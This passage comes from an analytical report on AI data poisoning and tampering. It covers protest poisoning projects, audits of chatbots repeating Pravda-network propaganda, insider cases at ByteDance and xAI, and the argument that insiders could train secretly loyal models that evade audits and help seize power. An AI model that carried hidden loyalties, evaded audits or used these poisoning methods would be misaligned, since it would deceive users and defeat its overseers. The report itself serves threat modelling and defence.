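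Other commenters doubted that Poison Fountain would work, because large developers already spend heavily on filtering their data and could train their filters on the public poison. Supporters replied that a language model writes new poison each time, so developers can't just search for known text. One commenter made the more basic objection that the research behind the project implanted a backdoor that produced gibberish when triggered. Poison Fountain has no trigger and is meant to make models worse in general. The 250-document figure, which press coverage of the movement often repeats, is therefore weak evidence about whether this project can succeed.

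These people seem hard to deter. They are anonymous, and *'Otrovat ćemo vam modele'* in 24sata relays The Register's report that they have backup infrastructure in case someone shuts the project down. They object to the models existing at all, so paying for data or honouring opt-outs would not satisfy them. The remaining option is to make the poison ineffective.

The wider movement is more mixed in its methods and aims. The Reddit group r/poisonai, which also started in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd claims as fact, for example that blue whales are orange or that watering a brick makes a house grow. Other people use tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. *AI Data Poisoning*, on Schneier on Security, describes a version from the internet company Cloudflare that even its free customers can switch on. A tarpit mainly wastes the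 crawler's computing resources, and the tarpit's owner succeeds when the crawler goes away, whether or not any model changes.

### Effects on deployed systems

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai had invented the story, in which Vice President JD Vance had bitten him. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* describes WKNA as a site that imitates a local newsroom and runs on false information and automated content, and says the Brave browser's assistant repeated the story too. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said its feature had been "deliberately tricked".

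So the protesters did affect a deployed product, but through retrieval. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature scans the web for relevant pages and writes its answer from them, so the false story did not have to enter anybody's training data. The speed of other hoaxes also points to retrieval. Schneier on Security, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours, far faster than a developer can train and release a new model.

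For training data, the evidence is much weaker. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on their own copies of models, not on a commercial service that had collected the images itself. No comparable experiment has been published for Poison Fountain. Rambler, in *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, summarises an article from the technology site MakeUseOf which concludes that nobody can prove a wide effect, partly because large AI companies rarely comment. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but this does not show that any worked. A company that had found damage would have good reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring.

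### Whether artists are adversaries

In their threat model, Shan and colleagues call the person who adds poisoned images "the attacker". Later in the paper, they describe this person as a content owner protecting intellectual property.

The case for artists who poison their images starts with their lack of alternatives. They can post a notice asking crawlers to stay away from a website, but developers can ignore it, and artists can't check whether they have. In a statement in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into 'Poison' for Generative AI Image Engines*, the Nightshade team says its goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training expensive enough that licensing becomes worthwhile. Three academics at Monash University go further in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026). They argue that poisoning can be ethical where the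 law permits serious injustice, and compare it with workplace sabotage and the Alabama bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks' protest.

*This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*, by Breen, reports that critics have compared Nightshade to illegal hacking. The law is unclear, but the Monash academics think US or UK computer misuse laws may apply. They also accept the objection that a poisoned model may hurt its users more than its developer, because people trust AI systems too much. The main concern in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* is hospitals and banks, whose systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks.

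The objection that poisoning harms third parties is much stronger against Poison Fountain than against Nightshade. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat notices immediately and loses little time, but someone who gets code with the wrong radius for the Earth may not notice until it fails. Nightshade does less harm to others, but it still affects people who use related prompts and anyone who trains on the pictures with permission without knowing they are poisoned.

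In a threat model, what these people can do matters more than whether they are called adversaries. An image developer has to list artists, since their poisoned pictures affect training whatever the motive. Segre, in *Envenenar la IA*, notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation of their training data, and the requirement makes no exception for well-meaning poisoners. Motive does affect the choice of defence, though. A useful test is whether the person would be satisfied if the developer left their data out. Poison Fountain's members would not be, but most artists who use Nightshade for protection presumably would, so for them the developer can honour opt-outs, buy licences and drop any protected image it finds.

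### Marking protective poison

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, propose that people who poison their data to protect it should also watermark it, so that authorised users can tell it is poisoned. In their example, a company publishes some of its driving videos for research groups to use, but wants to stop everyone else from training on them. It poisons every image and adds an invisible watermark. A laboratory that registers and accepts the licence receives a secret key and software that detects the watermark and removes the poison. Anyone else who trains on the files gets a useless model.

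The key is a list of numbers, one for each value in the image. The detector multiplies each image value by its key number and adds up the results. Whoever makes the watermark nudges some of the image values in the direction of the key, so marked images get higher totals than clean ones.

Zhu and colleagues prove how many values the mark has to cover. In their formulas, ε is the largest change allowed to any value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ω is a small error rate. If the same party adds the poison and the mark, it can keep them on separate values, and the mark must cover more than (2/ε²) × ln(1/ω) values. If a third party adds the mark afterwards, the poison can interfere with it, and the mark must cover more than (1/ε) × √(2d × ln(1/ω)) values, where d is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, with ε at 8/255 and ω at 1%, the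 mark must cover about 9,400 values if the same party adds both and 37,500 if a third party adds the mark. With that many values covered, a marked image scores higher than a clean one at least 98% of the time. These formulas assume a separate key for each image, but they also show that a single key can work for a whole dataset.

This scheme would protect a licensed laboratory from training on poison by accident, but not the users of a model whose developer took the images without a key. It also suits a company with a registration page better than an illustrator who posts pictures publicly. The scheme depends on outsiders being unable to strip the poison, but LightShed stripped Nightshade's poison without a key.

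### From motives to goals

The table gives the goal that each motive makes most likely. The last column is mostly inference.

| Motive | Who | Likely goal | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from evading a filter | Spammers, malware authors | The system accepts their mail or files and otherwise works normally | Costs that exceed the gain |
| Money from promotion | Companies | Assistants recommend or cite them | Publicity, removal from search results |
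| Harm to a rival or enemy | Buyers and organisers of fake reports | The system penalises one legitimate target | Checking reports before acting on them |
| Amusement | Tay's users | Offensive or absurd output that others will see | No quick, visible result |
| Self-protection | Artists, dataset owners | Their work is useless or costly to train on | Licences, opt-outs that developers respect |
| Drawing attention to AI's flaws | Some members of r/poisonai | An embarrassing error in a public product | Systems that check their sources |
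| Stopping AI | Poison Fountain | Models become worse in general | Probably nothing except failure |

One actor can belong in several rows. An artist may start using Nightshade to protect a portfolio and later, after losing work to an image generator, want the generator to fail. A group of 46,000 people will include pranksters as well as committed opponents of AI, and a marketer could join it too. A commenter in the Hacker News thread hinted, without evidence, that industry insiders with company shares could profit from Poison Fountain, because spoiling the open web would hurt new competitors most. A defender who has assumed one motive should therefore check what would change if the actor also had a second.

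Inferring who the attacker is from who benefits is also risky. Bursztein writes that Google has seen countless cases of attackers boosting legitimate content with fake activity. Some did it to cover their tracks, and others hoped that Google would punish the content's innocent owner.

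## Inferring intent from evidence in the case of the Pravda network

Unlike many artists and trolls, people who spread propaganda for a state seldom say openly what they want, so a defender has to infer their goal from indirect evidence. The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that some researchers believe exists mainly to change what chatbots say.

### Millions of articles and hardly any readers

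In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted 97 sites in the network. Most target a country, and others target a language, an organisation such as NATO or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. All their articles are copies. Software takes them from Russian state media and pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, translates them and posts them across the network.

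The researchers estimated the network's output by counting the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours. The average was 213 per site, which they scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network. This estimate is rough because a single Serbian-language site supplied over half of the sample, and the sample didn't include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days. In *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, counted more than 3.7 million articles in total, with France and Germany as the main targets.

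Output may have fallen since. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, the German public broadcaster NDR found that the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day. In June 2026 the average was about 100 a day.

Few people read what the Pravda network publishes. Its site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked to the network had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and automatic translation left errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS.

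VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign information operations, identifies the network's administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. ITC.ua names its owner as Yevhen Shevchenko, a web developer. The EU sanctioned him in July 2025.

### The case for machine readers

The American Sunlight Project argued that if people can barely use the Pravda network's pages, the operators probably built them for software. It called the technique LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of text in the hope that large language models (LLMs) will repeat its claims. As further evidence, it noted that the operators optimise the pages for search engines and created the network in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

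The report was more careful than much of the later coverage and listed two other possible motives, either of which could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web, so that people come across their articles through Wikipedia or other news sites. They may also be relying on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim after seeing it several times, especially if it seems to come from different sources.

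Poor usability fits several other explanations too. The sites could be aimed at search engines, since a page that ranks well can mislead people without any chatbot. They could also be the work of a contractor paid by the article, who would have no reason to fix the scrolling. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same report elsewhere dates the network's founding to early 2022. Centrum.cz also cites a profile of Shevchenko in which the EK Stratcom Centre, a group of exiled Russian specialists, counts 41 new domains between April and December 2022. If those dates are right, the operators began building the network before ChatGPT came out, though they could have adopted a new purpose later.

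The closest thing to an admission of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who spreads disinformation for Russia. The Decoder quotes him telling a conference that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI. The EK Stratcom Centre thinks he probably has some part in the network's influence on AI, but nobody has shown that he runs the network. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that a hack of his systems has exposed his backers and the extent of his work for Russia, so better evidence about his role may follow.

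### NewsGuard's 33%

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their responses and declined to answer in another 18%. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots (quoted in Meduza, 2025).

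NewsGuard's test could not establish that the chatbots got the false stories from the Pravda network. The network only copies material, so every false story on its sites also existed somewhere else, and a chatbot could have picked it up there. In June 2024, NewsGuard had found that ten chatbots reproduced Russian disinformation in general 31.8% of the time. Intent is even harder to establish, because a chatbot can give the same answer whether it is repeating a planted falsehood or an honest mistake.

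### The rival explanation and its test

A data void is a topic on which there is little reliable information, so poor sources dominate the search results. A chatbot that searches the web about such a topic may rely on propaganda simply because it finds nothing better.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, compared this explanation with grooming. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They worked from Manchester and Bern and ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, which gave 4 × 2 × 4 × 13 = 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8%, cited the network. The citations were unevenly spread:

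| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing the network | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| 5 on very specific claims from the network's own stories | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked in general, the network would have appeared across all types of prompt. It appeared only where the prompt asked about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, which is consistent with data voids. Most answers that cited the network also warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of the citations presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

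The averages combine products that differed widely. Almost all of the 34 citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so it must have cited the network in nearly a third of them. The 416 answers also came from only 13 prompts, which makes them much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different prompts, especially as most of the chatbots nearly always gave the same kind of answer when asked again.

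The test is also better evidence of whether grooming had succeeded than of whether anyone was attempting it. On intent, Alyukov and colleagues argue that operators who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But copying takes so little effort that the operators have no need to be selective, and a network that republishes everything will fill some voids whether or not they intend it to.

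### Whether the network has reached training data

The tests in early 2025 were run too early to show much about training. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive and found just 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site as of November 2024. Models already in use the following spring therefore had little chance to learn from the site through Common Crawl. A year later the archive held about 40,000 of the site's pages. If all were in one monthly crawl of 2 billion items, they would make up 0.002% of it.

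DFRLab then looked for signs that a model had memorised propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

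Archived text can therefore end up in a model, but often it doesn't. The experiment could not test the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab's prediction that the 40,000 pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes well beyond this evidence. The prediction relies partly on the 250-document figure from backdoor experiments.

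### Larger audits in 2026

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga ran a much larger test around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, while most went to overt Russian state media and institutions.

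The rate did not rise before the election, which the researchers take as a sign that the cause was how the assistants choose sources rather than coordinated interference. This is good evidence against a burst of activity aimed at the election, but weaker evidence against interference by a network that publishes at a steady rate all year. Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election had a similar problem, at a rate of 20.9%, so a campaign aimed at Latvia is an unlikely explanation.

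Data voids don't explain these results well either, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. A simpler explanation is that an assistant tends to look for sources in the language of the question, and Russian state media publish a great deal in Russian. The answers were generally factual, although the assistants rarely mentioned that a source was state-affiliated. Data voids may therefore explain many of the false claims in chatbots' answers, while the language of the question may explain many of the citations. However, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), as Riddle summarises it, found that language made only a marginal difference and that topic mattered much more.

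The best evidence for data voids comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI looked for claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Some of Mistral's eight answers said there was no evidence for the claim, and others stated it as fact.

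Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Many of these answers attributed the claim or added a warning. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%.

Other audits found lower rates. NDR's journalists asked chatbots 30 questions and got the Pravda network as a source in two cases. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. That comparison is useful to a defender because someone who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine.

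Chatbots have also cited propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Reporters Without Borders found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users in the EU obtain sanctioned material, according to the OECD incident monitor's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026). Both findings raise a legal problem for the chatbots' developers even if nobody set out to influence a model.

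### Why the rates range from 5% to 70%

These audits asked different questions and counted different things, so their percentages don't measure the same risk.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False stories the network had spread | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, 10 of them narrow | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
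| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | Citing the network | 8% |
| NDR | 30 queries | Citing the network | 7% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Recent false stories from three states | Failing to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions in Russian | Citing any hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| GDI | Claims chosen because they sit in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |

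Prompt wording also affects the results. The Insider reports that in the ISD study, neutral prompts produced references to Russian sources in 11% of cases, biased prompts in 18% and openly manipulative prompts in 24%. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

Obscure prompts are a reasonable way to look for a weakness, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often users will encounter it. Suppose an assistant cites the network in 12.5% of its answers to very specific questions, as in the experiment by Alyukov and colleagues, and never otherwise. If one question in a hundred is that specific, users will see a citation in about one answer in 800. Developers could replace the invented one in a hundred with the actual share from their logs, but outside researchers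 can't, because AI companies publish little about what people ask.

### The Social Design Agency documents

Output tests, however large, cannot show what the people behind a website intended, but documents that Bloomberg reported on in June 2026 might. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private Moscow company that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation.

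According to one planning document, about Germany, the project had created 200,000 web pages. The target was to edit 100 articles a month for search engines and use them to "train" six AI platforms a month. Another document proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with Russia-friendly claims inserted into the most-read pages. Baker and Bengani found three such sites, which their hosting provider had recently suspended.

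The files are probably genuine. Most carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers recognised the content and style from an earlier leak. Bloomberg also used historical internet records to confirm that the 42 websites in the screenshots had existed.

These documents contain a written aim to influence AI systems and a monthly target for doing so, which the output tests could not provide. They do not establish that the agency met the target. It is also unclear what "train" meant, since outsiders cannot train a company's model directly. The agency may have meant publishing pages for crawlers or feeding articles to chatbots in conversation. A contractor also has reasons to exaggerate, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets. In its assessment of one false story, the agency claimed 86 million views, of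 which 10 million came from 19 of the project's own contractors.

For now, the leak makes it more plausible that the Pravda network's operators want to influence chatbots, because at least one other contractor working for the Kremlin wanted to, but it doesn't record the operators' own plans. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, discusses the network and then writes that Russia's intent is "not in dispute", citing the agency's plans. But Baker and Bengani don't mention the Pravda network, and VIGINUM attributes it to TigerWeb, a different company. The agency and TigerWeb may have the same ultimate client or may copy each other's methods.

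### Intent, attempt, reach and effect

Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A defender can avoid this by asking four questions separately. Did someone want to change a model's answers? Did they act on that intention? Did their material reach a place where a model could learn from it or read it? Did the material change the model's answers?

| Question | Useful evidence | Pravda network | Social Design Agency |
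|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The operators' plans, messages and contracts | Plausible but circumstantial | Strong, if the files are genuine |
| Attempt | Pages or edits that investigators can trace to the operators | Mass publishing is certain; its purpose is not | Likely: real websites match the files |
| Reach | Crawl archives, search results, citations | Yes: about 40,000 archived English pages and some citations | Unknown |
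| Effect | The same questions with and without the material | 4 of 416 answers used its pages to support false claims; no demonstrated effect through training | Unknown |

Any of the four can be present without the others. A study in *Nature* in May 2026 traced state-controlled media from the web through training data to models' behaviour. In one part of the study, NPR reports, models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. But Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots. A government that controls its press to influence its own citizens can therefore change a model as a side effect. Reliable Russian News is the opposite case, with thousands of pages in the archive but no detectable trace in the model that DFRLab tested.

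Effect is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison. GDI came closest, by running matched questions on Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, and the claims may have been available on other sites. Still, the result illustrates why a citation is poor evidence that the cited page caused the answer.

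### Defences that depend on the explanation

Several precautions make sense whichever explanation of the network is right. An assistant can tell users when every source for a claim belongs to one side in a war, as Claude did in the Volnoye example. Developers can test the assistant with both obscure and ordinary questions in every language they support. Publishing reliable information also helps. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. Developers can also restrict which sites an assistant may read, though GDI's experiment suggests that this may remove the citation and leave the claim.

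If the problem is a data void, a good article may solve it for years, but a deliberate operator will respond to the first fix. The American Sunlight Project documented four successive address formats for the network's sites, so a fixed list of blocked addresses would have gone out of date. Against such an operator, developers need to keep monitoring, and governments can use sanctions. The operator's response is also evidence of intent. Operators who redesign pages in ways that help AI crawlers but not human readers or search rankings are probably trying to reach models.

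If the main cause is that assistants prefer sources in the user's language, neither more articles nor better attribution of the network will help much. In the Latvian audit, blocking the entire Pravda network would have removed about 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources. Developers would instead have to make assistants search across languages. This seems feasible, since Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish.

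## Adding insiders, suppliers and AI systems to the list

The operators of the Pravda network can only publish pages where a crawler may find them, while some of a developer's employees can make sure that a model trains on particular data. A complete list of possible attackers therefore includes people who work on the system, the companies that supply its data and software, and the AI systems that now write or filter part of that data.

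### What changes when the attacker is inside

Outsiders who poison web text cannot control whether it survives filtering, enters the training set or has the intended effect, so Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this method "spray and pray". The method can still work. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

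An insider can skip most of these obstacles. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested, a commenter who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus had to try about 190,000 pages. An employee who can write to the corpus after the filters have run needs to add only the 250. Even an employee who can write only to the unfiltered data has an advantage if they can read the filters' code. Suppose a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. An outsider has to get 250,000 into the crawl for 250 to survive, while the employee can test drafts on a copy of the filter and submit those that pass. (Some developers publish their filters, which gives outsiders the same advantage.)

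Insiders can also poison data in the last round of training, so that no later round weakens the effect. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, later fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the planted comments. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data, because companies expect attackers on the web and underestimate their own staff. Their explanation is plausible, but Banerjee and Aarne offer no measurements. An insider may also know which tests the developer runs before release, and can choose a behaviour those tests don't cover.

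Insiders are easier to identify than outsiders. A developer can list everyone who had access to a file, which nobody can do for a web page. Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider to face prosecution, although to their knowledge no court has decided whether US computer misuse law covers an employee who uses authorised access to corrupt a model.

### The ByteDance intern

In November 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It accused him of altering code to disrupt the training of its models, and blamed a dispute over how the team shared its resources (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). Chinese companies often sue employees, but suing an intern for so much is unusual, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case,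 report says* (2024).

The court found that Tian had broken his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the claim, and he lost all his wages, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that relayed his October 2026 interview with Bloomberg. Tian said he had stopped another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong and described it as tit for tat.

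The two accounts differ on what he did, and a finding of breach of contract is compatible with both. In both, he wanted computing time or was angry about not getting it, and was not trying to change how a model behaved. A defender who lists only people with something to gain from a model's answers would have left him out.

The penalty doesn't look like much of a deterrent either. Investors have since put nearly $30 million into Tian's new company.

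### Grok's standing instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a model reads before it answers. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One of these questions, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), was about a baseball player's statistics.

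xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that somebody had circumvented its review process for such changes. The company promised further checks on employees. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out, so its controls had failed twice in about three months.

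The motive is unknown. Gizmodo called the culprit's identity a "real mystery", and xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The political instruction suggests a political motive, but a prank or an employee's attempt to please a superior would have looked the same from outside. xAI itself described the change as "unauthorised", and it had an interest in doing so.

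The ByteDance case involved code and running programs. The Grok case involved a setting, and changing it fits the definition of data tampering because the model reads the setting as text. Neither insider changed training data, so the cases are good evidence that insiders misuse their access but weaker evidence that they will poison a dataset. The Grok change was conspicuous and easy to reverse. An insider who put the same bias into fine-tuning examples would leave no instruction for a colleague to find and delete.

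### Suppliers

A data supplier's staff have some of an insider's access, though the developer doesn't employ them. Companies such as Scale AI sell human-made examples and labels for fine-tuning, so their workers directly create data used late in training. The developer's background checks and access logs usually don't cover these workers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for outside data, but say researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove that nobody has altered it.

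Attackers can also tamper with data through software suppliers. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts rated how feasible various attacks on AI companies are. They rated attacks through software that a company builds on, including poisoned open-source machine learning components, as highly feasible even for amateurs. The study was about stealing research secrets, not corrupting models, but a malicious library that can read a training set can often change it as well.

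The travel company from the earlier example might hire a contractor to remove customers' names from its 20,000 support transcripts. The contractor could rewrite any transcript but would not appear on a list of the company's own employees.

### The argument about secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how insiders could give an AI system a secret loyalty, which may be the most consequential use of inside access. Such a system appears to serve an institution while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. A backdoor produces a few abnormal behaviours chosen in advance, whereas a secretly loyal system, as the paper defines it, would work flexibly towards its controller's interests in situations nobody had planned for.

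Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. AI systems surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy and cyber attack, and governments and armies deploy them widely.
2. It is possible to train such a system to pursue a hidden aim.
3. Somebody with enough power over a leading developer can do this without others noticing.
4. Auditors fail to find the loyalty before deployment.
5. The system helps to give its successors the same loyalty, until one of them is in a position to help seize power, for example by controlling military robots.

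Davidson and colleagues consider company executives the most likely culprits, though they also mention officials, senior employees and foreign states. Their argument is about what somebody could do, and they make no claim about how many such people would want to seize power. They think the stakes justify precautions even if the motive is rare.

The third premise looks weak because many people would have to miss the change. Davidson and colleagues accept this for the systems of 2025, when inserting a loyalty took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was basic and easy to discover. They reply that automation removes the people who might notice, since an executive with exclusive access to AI systems that do research could have them do all the work.

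A change is more likely to go unreported when fewer people are in a position to notice it. Suppose 20 people work on a training run and each has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting the change. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With three people it is 73%. The calculation assumes that people act independently, so it overstates the chance of a report when an executive can give them all the same cover story. The number of human witnesses may already be falling. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

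However, AI systems that replace human staff could also notice tampering and report it. Davidson and colleagues accept that other models might detect and oppose the first attempt, and they want developers to train research systems to refuse such work. Detection tools will improve as well, but Davidson and colleagues answer that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or may not get to see the training data and the inside of the model. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether auditors will have access to strong AI, the training data and the inside of the model, which companies and governments can still decide.

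Another objection is that all the evidence is experimental. Nobody has found a secret loyalty in a deployed system. In the closest experiment, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour one politician in a narrow set of circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then they found little.

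Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 examples at a time for how worrying they were. When one example in eight was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the top rating were poisoned. A batch of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned examples, so the model gave most of them a lower rating, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three top-rated examples was poisoned.

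This supports the fourth premise when auditors see only a model's answers, but counts against it when they see the data. It provides little evidence about the second premise, because these models had learned a narrow behaviour and did not plan anything. Even that behaviour took far more training examples than a simple backdoor and appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in training. Auditors who inspect the data might still miss subtler poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

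### How much each attacker needs

Lists of attackers often rank them by resources. The research organisation RAND published a widely used scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), with five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Each level describes a single operation and includes the abilities of the levels below it. The last column, which is not RAND's, roughly places the attacks in this report on that scale.

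| Level | People, time and budget | RAND's examples | Tampering that needs about this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Buying lapsed domains, timing a Wikipedia edit, running Nightshade |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Posting comments on thousands of websites |
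| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also any insider | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | Changing a system prompt or fine-tuning data from inside |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Leading state-sponsored groups | Recruiting or placing an employee at a well-guarded developer |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, state support | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Covertly giving a leading model a lasting loyalty from outside the company |

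RAND designed the scale for the theft of model weights, the parameters of a trained model, and left data poisoning out of its list of attacks. An attacker can poison web data without getting into the company, as a thief would have to. A developer could therefore protect its weights against OC4 attackers and still train on images from a domain that an OC1 attacker bought for a few dollars.

The level also depends on the operation, not on who pays for it. Using software to copy articles onto 97 websites probably takes no more than OC2 or OC3 resources, even if the client is a state.

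Insiders don't fit the scale well. RAND put them in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate, though it acknowledged that insiders have far less money and expertise. Tian, for example, needed only his work account. Chief executives fit even less well. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business, so an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model might need few of the resources listed in the OC5 row.

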